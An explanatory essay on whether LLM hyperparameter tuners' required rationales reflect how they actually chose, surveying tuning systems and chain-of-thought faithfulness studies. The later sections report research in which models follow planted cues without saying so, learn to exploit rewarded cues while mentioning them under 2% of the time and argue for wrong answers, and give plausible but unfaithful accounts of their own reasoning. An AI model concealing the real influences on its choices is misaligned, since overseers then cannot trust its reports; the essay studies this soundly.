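# Language models that must explain each tuning decision: do their stated reasons show how they chose?

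## How a language model tunes a system and where its explanations come from

Hyperparameter optimisation, or tuning, is the search for good values of the settings that someone must fix before a machine-learning model starts to train. Two examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and dropout, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random to discourage the network from memorising its data. People have long done this search by hand or with statistical software. In the last few years they have also used large language models, which read the results so far and write out the next values to try. Unlike the statistical software, a language model can give a reason for each choice in ordinary sentences, but researchers disagree about whether those sentences show how the model chose.

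### A search with few trials

One complete set of values is a configuration. To test it, someone trains the system with those values and scores the result on data that the training did not use. The configuration and its score together make a trial. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, write the problem as one minimisation inside another:

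$$\lambda^{\star} = \arg\min_{\lambda}\ \mathcal{L}_V(\lambda, w^{\star}(\lambda)) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{\star}(\lambda) = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_T(\lambda, w)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the configuration, $w$ is the weights that training finds, $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the error on the training data, and $\mathcal{L}_V$ is the error on the held-out data. Solving the inner problem takes a whole training run, so trials are scarce. Many studies of language-model tuning allow 10 to 40 trials.

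Take an invented case. Someone is tuning an image classifier with two settings and has run three trials:

| Trial | Learning rate | Dropout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 84.0% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 83.2% |

Bayesian optimisation, the standard statistical approach, first fits a model to such a table. The model, often a Gaussian process, predicts a score for every untried configuration, with a margin of uncertainty. The method then computes a number for each candidate that rises with both the predicted score and the margin, and picks the candidate with the largest number. A common choice is expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(\lambda) - f_{\text{best}})]$. This is the average amount by which the new score $f(\lambda)$ would beat the best so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

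Suppose the fitted model predicts 84.5% for a learning rate of 0.001 and dropout of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a learning rate of 0.0028 and the same dropout, it predicts 84.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best score so far is 84.0%, so the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for the first candidate and 0.2 for the second. The method tries the first candidate next, mostly because its predicted score is so uncertain.

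The reason for that choice is a calculation that anyone with the numbers can repeat, but it is harder to put into words. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) wanted to pass a classical optimiser's internal state to a language model. They ruled out Gaussian processes because of their high-dimensional posterior, and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a popular form of Bayesian optimisation, because its density estimates are difficult to summarise in natural language. They chose CMA-ES, an evolutionary method whose state consists of an average configuration, a step size and a labelled matrix. Researchers in this field often complain that automated tuning is opaque. *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (2025), for example, lists black-box behaviour among the drawbacks of existing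 tools.

### One turn of the loop

A language model can replace the statistical method in the same cycle of proposing, testing and proposing again, called an optimisation loop. Zhang and colleagues built an early one with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their first prompt for tuning a neural network gives the goal (the lowest validation error), the budget of ten configurations, and a description of five settings with their permitted ranges and default values. The model replies with a configuration in JSON, a text format of named values. A script trains the network with those values and sends back the error, and the model proposes again. The model can receive the history of earlier trials as one long conversation or as a list in a single message, and the two formats performed about equally well.

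In the invented case, the fourth turn starts with a prompt that contains the goal, the ranges and the three rows of the table. The model proposes a learning rate of 0.001 and dropout of 0.1. If the developer has required a reason, the model adds one, such as "the lower learning rate gained 3 points, and more dropout lost 0.8." The script runs the trial and appends a fourth row, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

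Studies disagree about how well language models tune systems. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo beat random search 81% of the time over 32 tasks with ten trials each, while the better of two Bayesian optimisers did so 56% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of training time to tune 14 settings of a small language model, and found that classical methods did better than the language models that searched the same fixed space.

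Some tuning loops never produce a reason. One is LLMTuna, a tuner released with *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic training data. It consists of two calls. The first, *suggest*, sends a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the paper's experiments) the context so far and a form with a slot for every setting, so the model returns its proposal as values in a fixed format. The second, *observe*, adds the configuration and its score to the history. On the next *suggest* call, the model sees its instructions, a description of each setting, a summary of the training code, and every past trial in order.

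The instructions require every proposal to "either improve the best or teach you something specific". That seems to invite reasoning, and the model can use up to 300 tokens (word fragments) to think before it answers. But the history contains only configurations and scores. A search ends after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row bring no real gain. In the one comparison Stern and colleagues report, LLMTuna reached an error of 0.9780 bits per byte at its tenth trial, while TPE reached 0.9808 at its twenty-second and did not improve further. So a loop can tune well, at least on that task, without recording why it tried any configuration.

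### Four places where an explanation can arise

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An explanation can therefore influence only what the model writes after it.

The earliest place an explanation can appear is the reasoning trace, the longer text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) gives an example from an agent that is choosing the shape of a language model. In the trace, the agent goes through numbered options, describes one as medium-sized and maybe a good candidate, and raises the concern that another, with an embedding width of 1,024, would need far more computation. It then gives a configuration with a width of 256. The paper presents this as an example of superficial reasoning from before the agent's training. Nobody asked the agent to justify its choice in the trace, which is working text and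 can contain false starts that never reach the answer.

Developers who use commercial models may never see that text. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get only a summary written by a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns the summary by default when thinking is on, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. Anthropic also warns that several recent models may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the ordinary response, so developers can't rely on getting the raw reasoning by requiring the model to give a reason.

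OpenAI likewise describes its models' reasoning tokens as internal. A developer in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* took the documentation to mean that the service withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary. The developer also learned that gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights, does give full access. A stored "reasoning trace" from a commercial tuner may therefore be one model's summary of another model's text.

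A rationale is shorter, and the model writes it because it was asked to. Several systems require one. For example, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested a tuner that returns a short rationale with each configuration. The developer can have the model write the rationale before the values. Zhang and colleagues did so in one version of their prompt, which requires a line headed "Analysis", on what has worked and what to choose next, followed by one headed "Config".

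Over ten trials, GPT-4 Turbo beat random search on 81% of tasks whether or not it was asked for the analysis. Over thirty trials it did better without the analysis, 91% against 78%, though these are single runs. In one study, Ferreira and colleagues required their code-editing agent to open with a line on "what you changed and why" but told their fixed-space agent to give no explanation. They also switched off the model's thinking mode in their main experiments, so the fixed-space agent left neither a reasoning trace nor an explanation in those runs.

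The model can also give its reason after the values, for instance when a form lists the learning rate, then dropout, then the reason. In that case, the written reason cannot have changed the values. It could still be true, since the network may have computed the relevant consideration earlier and put it into words later. A reason written first may also only justify a choice that was already settled, so experiments are needed to show whether the order matters in practice.

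Finally, someone may ask for a report after the run on what was tried, what worked, and why the search went where it did. Even if the same model writes the report, it starts from what the loop stored, which in a history like LLMTuna's is values and scores. In a fresh call, the model has no access to the computation behind an earlier trial, so it has to guess why those values were chosen from the sequence of trials, much as an outsider would.

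### Faithful, plausible, grounded, predictive

People often use one word for several different merits of an explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, separates faithfulness (the explanation reflects the underlying computation) from plausibility (it looks coherent and understandable to people) and utility (it helps them achieve their goals). For tuning, it helps to distinguish four properties. A faithful explanation correctly reports what produced the decision. A plausible one sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A grounded one makes only true factual claims about the system or the data. A predictive one lets a reader correctly forecast what the model would choose if something were different, such as if trial 2 had scored 79%.

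An explanation can have any of these and lack another, as the proposal of 0.001 and 0.1 shows:

- Plausible but unfaithful: most engineers would accept the stated reason, and they would accept it just as readily if the model would have written 0.001 after any results whatever.
- Faithful but implausible: "0.001 is what people usually use" might be the exact truth about the choice, and it would persuade hardly anyone that the choice was a good one.
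- Grounded but unfaithful: the gain of 3 points and the loss of 0.8 are both there in the table, even if neither had any effect on the proposal.
- Predictive but unfaithful: a reader who believes the stated reason may forecast the next few proposals correctly, simply because habit and good sense happen to recommend the same values.

Faithfulness does not guarantee grounding either. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked for tuning advice and a model that assumed, without being told, that the user had a neural network. The model then suggested regularisation (methods, such as dropout, that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), which may have been the wrong remedy. An explanation that reported this assumption would have been faithful but based on something nobody had established.

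The same study shows how easily a plausible explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. In one excerpt, the error rises after a change, and GPT-4 suggests that the higher learning rate and lower depth made training overshoot the minimum, then reverses both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge concerns about whether such explanations are faithful, but add that the reasoning they saw was consistent and showed an understanding of how the settings interact. That is good evidence that the explanations agree with textbook advice on tuning, but much weaker evidence of how the model chose the settings, since a model trained on textbooks can write such text whether or not that reasoning led to its choice.

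### What else could have produced the proposal

The reason stated in the fourth turn supports a lower learning rate, but it would fit 0.002 just as well as 0.001, so something else must have determined the exact value.

One candidate is a habitual default. A learning rate of 0.001 is among the most common in published code, and the neural-network prompt of Zhang and colleagues lists it as the default, so a model could choose it without consulting the trials. Rodrigues and colleagues saw roughly this behaviour. On one of their eight datasets, random search reached 82.4% accuracy, while five of the seven language models they tested stayed between 73% and 75%, close to the 73.5% of the default configuration at which every run began. The other two models reached 82%. Because the prompt also showed the default as the best configuration so far, the result does not show whether the five models were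 following a habit from training or staying close to whatever values the prompt contained.

*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step tuning, reports a starker case, in which the small model Gemma2-2B repeated the baseline configuration at all five turns. Three stronger models in the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B, each opened with a different change that lowered accuracy. All three then made the same second proposal, to return to the baseline and set the learning rate to 0.002. A shared habit would produce this agreement, but shared good judgement might too.

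Other, less obvious factors may also explain the model's choice. The learning rates in the table are 0.01 and 0.003, and the usual next value is 0.001, so the model may have continued the number pattern and ignored the accuracies. It may also have chosen which setting to change based on its instructions. LLMTuna's prompt includes the advice that most of the result comes from depth and two learning rates, and a model that follows this advice can still cite the trials as its reason. Chance plays a part too, because the model samples its output, and Zhang and colleagues got different results from repeated runs even with the sampling randomness set to zero. Finally, the trial history may have had little effect. One language-model method that Ferreira and colleagues tested had every earlier memory crash in its prompt and still crashed in 48% of its trials, not far below the 56% for random search.

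Several of these can shape a single proposal. The 3-point gain might have determined the direction of the change, while habit determined the number. The model might then have added the remark about dropout because it was true and made the case look fuller. In that case, the rationale would be faithful about the direction but would not explain the number. Its wording would be the same whether all of it or none of it described how the model chose.

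## The case that required explanations make tuning transparent

People who build tuners that explain their choices usually start by criticising older tools. Bayesian optimisation uses only past settings and scores, with no information about what dropout does to a network or what the data describe. Liu, Gao and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argue that this makes users trust the tools less. People want to know how each setting affects the model and why the tool picked a particular value, and when they can't find out, they often prefer to tune by hand. Liu and colleagues built AgentHPO, an early language-model tuner, partly to provide those explanations.

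A language model can connect a tuning change to things an engineer would ask about, such as the data, the network's architecture and the results of earlier trials. If the model has to write down that connection every time, the argument goes, the record of the search also explains it. Saadallah, Andó and Orosz (2026), in *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting*, say that practitioners can then audit the tuner's decisions, trust them and perhaps reuse what they learn, and that Bayesian optimisation does not allow this. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Tuning*, say that the text in their system records why the tuner proposed a change, what it changed and how the results changed. An ordinary log of settings and scores already records the changes and results, so the case for required explanations depends on the reasons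 given for each change.

### What the model has to write

AgentHPO divides the work between two language-model agents. The Creator reads the log of earlier trials and proposes settings, and the Executor edits the configuration file, runs the training and writes an analysis of the result. The Creator's prompt puts a "Thought" before the "Final Answer" but doesn't specify what the thought should contain. In a run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, GPT-4 attached a comment to each value in its fourth trial. It described the learning rate of 0.0001 as promising in the third trial, and the batch size of 96 as lying between the sizes in the first two. The prompt doesn't guarantee that a reason will appear in the log, since the one that Liu and colleagues print for GPT-3.5's best trial lists nine settings and no reason for any of them.

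Later designs prescribe more of the content. In *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, an ordinary program first condenses the trials into a structured summary. A small language model, the analysis agent, must then follow four steps:

1. Identify the main problem, such as overfitting (the network memorises its training data and does worse on new data).
2. Judge which kinds of setting could fix it.
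3. Pick the single setting likely to matter most.
4. Explain the choice in terms of cause and effect.

The first model's answer has six parts: the diagnosis, the likely impact of each setting, the setting to change, the new value or direction, the reasoning, and the expected outcome. A second small model reads this analysis and writes a brief justification and then the values for the next trial.

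Saadallah and colleagues' tuner, LLM-AutoOpt, confines the reasons to fields inside a JSON reply, so that free text can't disrupt the program that reads the reply. Its prompt contains much more background than AgentHPO's, including statistics about the data (for example, how strongly each reading depends on earlier ones), a description of the network, limits on every setting, and the best configurations from a previous run of Bayesian optimisation.

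Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, wanted explanations that read more like a scientist's notes. BORA is a tool for scientific experiments, such as finding the mixture of chemicals that produces hydrogen fastest. Bayesian optimisation runs the search until it stalls, and then a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the paper) may step in with what Cissé and colleagues call a comment. A comment contains insights into the progress so far and a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a name, a rationale, a confidence level and a point to test. For the invented image classifier, with its three trials, a comment could look like this:

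| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Insights | Accuracy rose by 3 points when the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.003. It then fell by 0.8 points when dropout rose from 0.1 to 0.3. |
| Hypothesis name | Smaller steps |
| Rationale | Training still overshoots at 0.003, so a lower rate should get closer to the minimum. More dropout hurt, so it goes back to 0.1. |
| Confidence | High |
| Point to test | Learning rate 0.001, dropout 0.1 |

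This explanation gives the engineer a summary of the evidence, a theory about the network and a prediction that the fourth trial will test, which is much more than a Gaussian process would provide.

### Where the text goes next

Several of these systems also use the explanation as an input. AgentHPO appends the settings, the reasons and the results to its log, which the Creator can load before the next proposal. BORA puts all earlier comments into the prompt, along with the data, whenever it calls the language model again. A reason can therefore influence later trials even if it did not influence the trial it came with. LLM-AutoOpt's published workflow, by contrast, mentions only the new error score as feedback to the model.

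Language-Guided Tuning has the most elaborate arrangement. It edits a training run while the run is in progress. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), an agent called the Advisor proposes a change. The program trains for one more epoch with that change, starting from a saved copy of the network, and a second agent, the Evaluator, compares the two versions. The change survives only if the Evaluator prefers the new version and

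$$S_{\text{val}}(\hat{M}_t) > S_{\text{val}}(M^{\star}) + \eta_t$$

Here $S_{\text{val}}$ is the score on held-out data, $\hat{M}_t$ and $M^{\star}$ are the results of the new version and of the best version accepted so far, and $\eta_t$ is a margin that guards against accepting an improvement that was due to luck. If the change fails, the program goes back to the saved copy. The history keeps the Advisor's and Evaluator's text either way.

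A third agent turns the Evaluator's remarks into advice for the Advisor. In one example, the Advisor switched to a training algorithm called SGD because it might generalise better on image tasks. Performance dropped, and the third agent told the Advisor to avoid SGD for this task. Anyone reading the history can trace the idea, the failure and the new instruction, which is the kind of transparency that supporters of this view have in mind.

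But the margin tests only the settings, so a change passes if it raises the score far enough, however good or bad the stated reason is. BORA similarly measures how far to trust its language model by whether the model's recent suggestions beat the best result so far, or how far they fell short. When this value is higher, BORA returns to the model sooner.

BORA's language model also doesn't explain every choice. It plays no part in the ordinary steps of Bayesian optimisation, so it gives no reasons for them. When the search has stalled, BORA checks the average uncertainty of its statistical model. If that is above 50% of the highest uncertainty seen so far, the language model proposes points freely. If it is between 30% and 50% of that maximum, the language model picks two of five candidates computed by the statistical method. Its rationale can then explain, at most, why it preferred those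 two, because the statistical method determined which five were available.

### The evidence for transparency

Saadallah and colleagues compared their tuner's explanations with and without the background information. They used Qwen2.5-72B to tune a network that forecasts the weather 40 minutes ahead from measurements in Jena, Germany. Without the background, the explanations were generic and mostly based on earlier error scores. With it, the model linked its changes to the network or to patterns in the data. For instance, it would justify lowering dropout by saying that the network was underfitting, meaning it had not learned enough even from its training data.

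Saadallah and colleagues compare the explanations by giving samples and describing how they differ. They didn't count how many explanations of each kind were specific, or check how many of the specific ones were true. The result is still plausible, since a model given information about the data has more to mention.

The background improved the forecasts too. Without it, the model often just trained for many more epochs, while the full version reached the lowest error of all the methods compared. This is some evidence that the background affected the choices, but it doesn't show which information in it did. The background included the best configurations from Bayesian optimisation, and the full version's proposals often resembled them. Saadallah and colleagues also set the permitted ranges around the best configuration so far. Most of a proposal's values could therefore come from that configuration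 even when the explanation was about trends in the weather.

*ECCO* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler can apply many optional transformations, called passes, and the speed of the resulting program depends on which ones it runs and in what order. ECCO's language model reads 56 statistics about a program, such as its number of branches. It writes a rationale that predicts what certain passes will do, and then lists the passes.

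To check the rationales, Pan and colleagues ran the compiler and recorded how each pass changed the code and its estimated running time. They then gave this evidence to five other language models, which judged whether each rationale was consistent with it. The table shows the share of rationales each judge approved, averaged over seven sets of test programs and for opencv alone, the set where the strictest judge approved the smallest share.

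| Judge | Average | opencv |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.96% | 56.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.89% | 65.63% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 96.47% | 96.88% |
| GPT-5 chat | 97.08% | 96.88% |
| Kimi K2 | 99.84% | 100% |

On two of the seven sets, all five judges approved every rationale. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that language models can be lenient judges, but treat the strictest judge's 79% as a strong lower bound.

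That seems too confident. On opencv, the judges' approval rates ranged from 56% to 100%, so some of them must have been wrong about many rationales. Even a strict judge can approve a false claim. ECCO already measures how each pass changes the number of instructions of each type, so a short script could have checked many of the predictions exactly. Still, the audit is far better evidence than a few samples, and it suggests that most of these rationales are likely to be roughly right about what the passes do, at least on the simpler programs.

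### A true statement may not be the reason

Pan and colleagues say they measured faithfulness, but their judges tested whether the rationale was grounded, by comparing it with the effects of the passes on the program. A test of faithfulness would have to compare the rationale with whatever led the model to list those passes.

"Why this setting?" can mean either why the setting works or why the tuner chose it, so the two are easy to confuse. A fact about the network or the program can completely answer the first question and have nothing to do with the second.

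ECCO's training data show how far a stated rationale can be from the way the passes were chosen. Pan and colleagues first used a search algorithm to find fast sequences of passes. A second program then removed every pass that made no difference, which cut the average sequence from 18.5 passes to 4.5. After that, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rationales. Claude saw the full record of what each pass had achieved, but they told it to write as if it were predicting those effects from the original program alone. If the record showed that the number of branch instructions had fallen, Claude had to write that it expected the fall because the program started with many branches.

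A rationale of this kind can be accurate in every detail, but it doesn't describe how the sequence was chosen, because the search algorithm tried many sequences and kept the ones that ran fast. It would still pass ECCO's audit. The trained model may work differently, since it writes its rationale before the sequence, but it learned to write rationales from these examples.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary tuning. In AgentHPO's run on CIFAR-10, GPT-4 started with a learning rate of 0.001, explaining that the value is in the middle of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale and is often a good starting point. Both reasons are true, since the range ran from 0.00001 to 0.1 and 0.001 is a very common default. Either reason would have been enough to produce the value, so checking that they are true doesn't show whether GPT-4 relied on one or both. Someone could find out by moving the range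 so that its middle was 0.01 and asking again.

A false reason can also accompany a successful change. Lu and colleagues print the text agents wrote about an accepted change to a network that predicts wine quality. The network had an R² of −3.77 on its training data and 0.21 on held-out data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, so the network did much worse than guessing the average on its training data. One agent thought regularisation might be holding the network back and removed weight decay, a form of regularisation. Another raised dropout from 0.1 to 0.3 to add regularisation, because the held-out score was better than the training score, "suggesting potential overfitting".

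That is backwards, because overfitting normally makes the training score better than the held-out score. The two agents gave different figures for the current dropout rate, 0.2 and 0.1. Yet the combined change, which also quadrupled the learning rate, raised the held-out R² to 0.58. The Evaluator accepted it and credited it with fixing "overfitting patterns". The bad diagnosis may well have been the second agent's real reason for raising dropout, in which case its explanation was faithful but wrong. An audit like ECCO's should reject that explanation, but it would approve a correct one that the model made up after choosing the change.

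### The reply: the reason comes first

Defenders of required explanations have a good answer to some of this. ECCO's training rationales came after the choice, but a tuner can write its reason before it writes any values. Let $h$ be the prompt, including the trial history, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $\lambda$ be the configuration. When the rationale comes first, the model generates the pair with probability

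$$p(r, \lambda \mid h) = p(r \mid h)\; p(\lambda \mid r, h)$$

The second factor contains $r$, so the distribution of values can depend on the words of the rationale. If the model has just written that more dropout hurt performance, it may be less likely to write a high dropout rate next. AgentHPO's prompt, ECCO and the second model in the expert-block tuner all put the rationale before the values. Language-Guided Tuning's printed examples put the new values before the explanation, so this reply doesn't apply to them.

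The formula allows the rationale to influence $\lambda$ but doesn't guarantee that it does. If $p(\lambda \mid r, h)$ is the same for every rationale the model might have written, the rationale has no effect on $\lambda$.

ECCO offers some indirect evidence that writing the reason helps. Pan and colleagues trained one version of their smallest model without rationales and another on rationales that lacked the evidence from the compiler. In the best of 32 attempts on each program, the full version cut estimated running time by 19.0% compared with the compiler's standard setting. The version with weaker rationales cut it by 17.6%, and the one with none by 16.3%. Pan and colleagues conclude that causal reasoning is the main source of the performance.

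The results support a weaker conclusion, that learning to write a rationale first led to better choices on average. Accurate rationales helped more than weak ones. But rationales without the evidence delivered almost half of the gain, so part of the benefit may come from working through the problem in steps, regardless of their content. The complete ECCO system also gives the model's sequence to a genetic algorithm, which alters it at random and keeps improvements, so the final sequence may contain passes that aren't in the rationale. This raises the saving to 24.4%, compared with 19.4% for the largest model alone.

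The design of the expert-block tuner is the best support for the view that required explanations make tuning transparent. The model that writes the values receives the current score, the recent trend and the permitted ranges, but it relies on the other model's analysis for the details of earlier trials. Its instructions also require it to base its decision strictly on that analysis. If earlier trials affect the new values in any detail, most of that effect has to pass through text a person can read. This is an advantage over a single model that receives everything at once.

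Even so, the analysis recommends a specific number before arguing for it, so the second model could copy the number and ignore the argument. The number may also be partly due to chance. The tuner's designers found that small models suggested widely varying learning rates when given the same prompt repeatedly, and they designed the structured summary partly to reduce this variation. Cissé and colleagues likewise warn that their model's reasoning can differ considerably between runs of the same prompt.

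The other half of the reply is that people can check a specific claim. An engineer who reads that a better held-out score suggests overfitting can see the mistake at once, which a bare proposal to set dropout to 0.3 would not have revealed. People can also test whether a stated reason affected the choice. If the tuner returns to a dropout of 0.1 because 0.3 lost 0.8 points, it should have been more willing to stay at 0.3 had that trial gained 0.8 points instead. Anyone with access to the loop can change that one score in the history and run the turn again. A vague reason, such as "these values balance stability and speed", implies no such prediction, so it leaves much less to test.

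## The case that stated reasons are often not the real ones

Requiring a reason makes a tuner more transparent only if the model tends to give the real one. Sceptics see little reason to expect this, first because of how language models learn to write reasons. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. That writing is full of justifications, including tuning guides that explain why someone lowered a learning rate, so the model learns what people tend to write after "because". This training never compares the words with the computation inside the model, so it rewards a reason that fits the context as much as a true one.

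Later stages of training don't obviously correct this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and developers often reward a reasoning model for reaching the right final answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that current methods of this kind don't reward a model for getting the intermediate steps right or for putting its reasoning into words.

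Developers also train models on ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer an explanation that leaves out an awkward influence. Chua and Evans tested this in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) by having GPT-4o rate responses from models whose answers a planted cue had influenced. Responses that left out the cue beat responses that mentioned it between 65% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the cue. Some of these figures have very wide margins of error, and GPT-4o stood in for developers' actual raters. The result suggests that ratings could train models to leave out such influences, but the study didn't measure whether they do.

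A language model can explain its answer by describing a method it didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

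The model did not add the way it said it did, although its description is plausible and the method it describes is correct and predicts the model's answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn its own way of doing them. The same could be true of learning rates, since plenty of text shows how people justify their choice of one, but not how a neural network makes that choice.

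The model gave this explanation after its answer, so this is most like a tuner that writes its reason after the values. But the researchers also found misleading text written before the answer. When Claude had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote out a calculation, but they could find no trace of it inside the network. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

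### Planting a cue

Tracing a network this way takes hours of work even for a short prompt, and it reveals only part of the computation. Most researchers therefore test explanations from the outside, by adding a cause of their own and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
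3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If the cue switches 30 answers out of 100, and 12 of those 30 explanations mention the professor, the rate is 40%. The rate's name is broader than what the experiment measures, because an explanation could mention the professor and still be wrong about everything else that shaped the answer. An explanation that leaves the professor out is more informative because, unless the answer switched by chance, it omits something that changed the answer.

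Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the models worked examples with the options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). In another, they added a suggested answer to the prompt. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the cues.

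Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated the experiment with two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Claude mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

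Chen and colleagues then trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, hoping that if it relied more on its written reasoning, it would also report more there. The reporting rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the cue in under 2% of cases. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. A tuner trained only on the scores it achieves would similarly get no reward for reporting a shortcut.

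### Newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of cue. Five kinds were text added to the prompt, and these switched 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

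The kind of cue mattered almost as much as the model:

| Cue | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The lowest rate is the most worrying for tuning, because a tuner sees its own earlier proposals at every turn. These results suggest that if it repeats a value mainly because it chose that value before, its rationale may well omit that reason.

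Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of judge models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor cue rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Much of the difference probably arises because a keyword search finds any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of independent thought. A tuning rationale can likewise mention trial 2 without presenting it as a reason.

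These rates are for the reasoning trace. The answer text, which the user sees, mentions the cue much less often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a cue influenced an open-weight model. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the cue and the answer text did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In an extreme case, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers, by Young's keyword count.

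The lower figures are more relevant here because a tuner's rationale is normally part of its answer. But Young's prompt told the models to select one answer without asking them to justify it, so some answer texts may have omitted the cue because they gave almost no explanation at all. A model that must fill in a reason field might mention more.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether changing the prompt makes models more likely to mention hints in the questions they answer. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When told to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning barely changed this (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported a hint in 68.2%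 of trials where the question contained none. In a separate comparison, this instruction also made the models more likely to follow the hints, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

The 20.7% figure looks worse than Young's partly because it counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so had no influence to report. Across all the main conditions, the models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those trials, or 70%. This second figure is skewed in the models' favor, since about a third of the trials included an instruction to report hints.

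The false reports matter more when explanations are required. If a form has a field for "which earlier trial influenced this choice", the model will probably list a trial even if no trial influenced it.

### Cues that agree with the model

Most hidden-cue studies discard the cases where the answer didn't change, but Cornish and Rogers (2025) kept them in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested R1 on 445 short logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. R1 solved all but one without a cue. They then added a developer's note that the correct answer was (A), which was true for 146 of the puzzles and false for the other 299.

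| The note was | R1 mentioned it | R1 rechecked its reasoning | Rechecking without the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.4% | 45.2% | 62.3% |
| Wrong | 94.6% | 99.7% | 62.9% |

The false note switched R1 from a correct answer to (A) in only 31 puzzles, and R1 mentioned the note in 30 of them, so it would score 97% by the usual method. But R1 almost never mentioned the true note in its reasoning.

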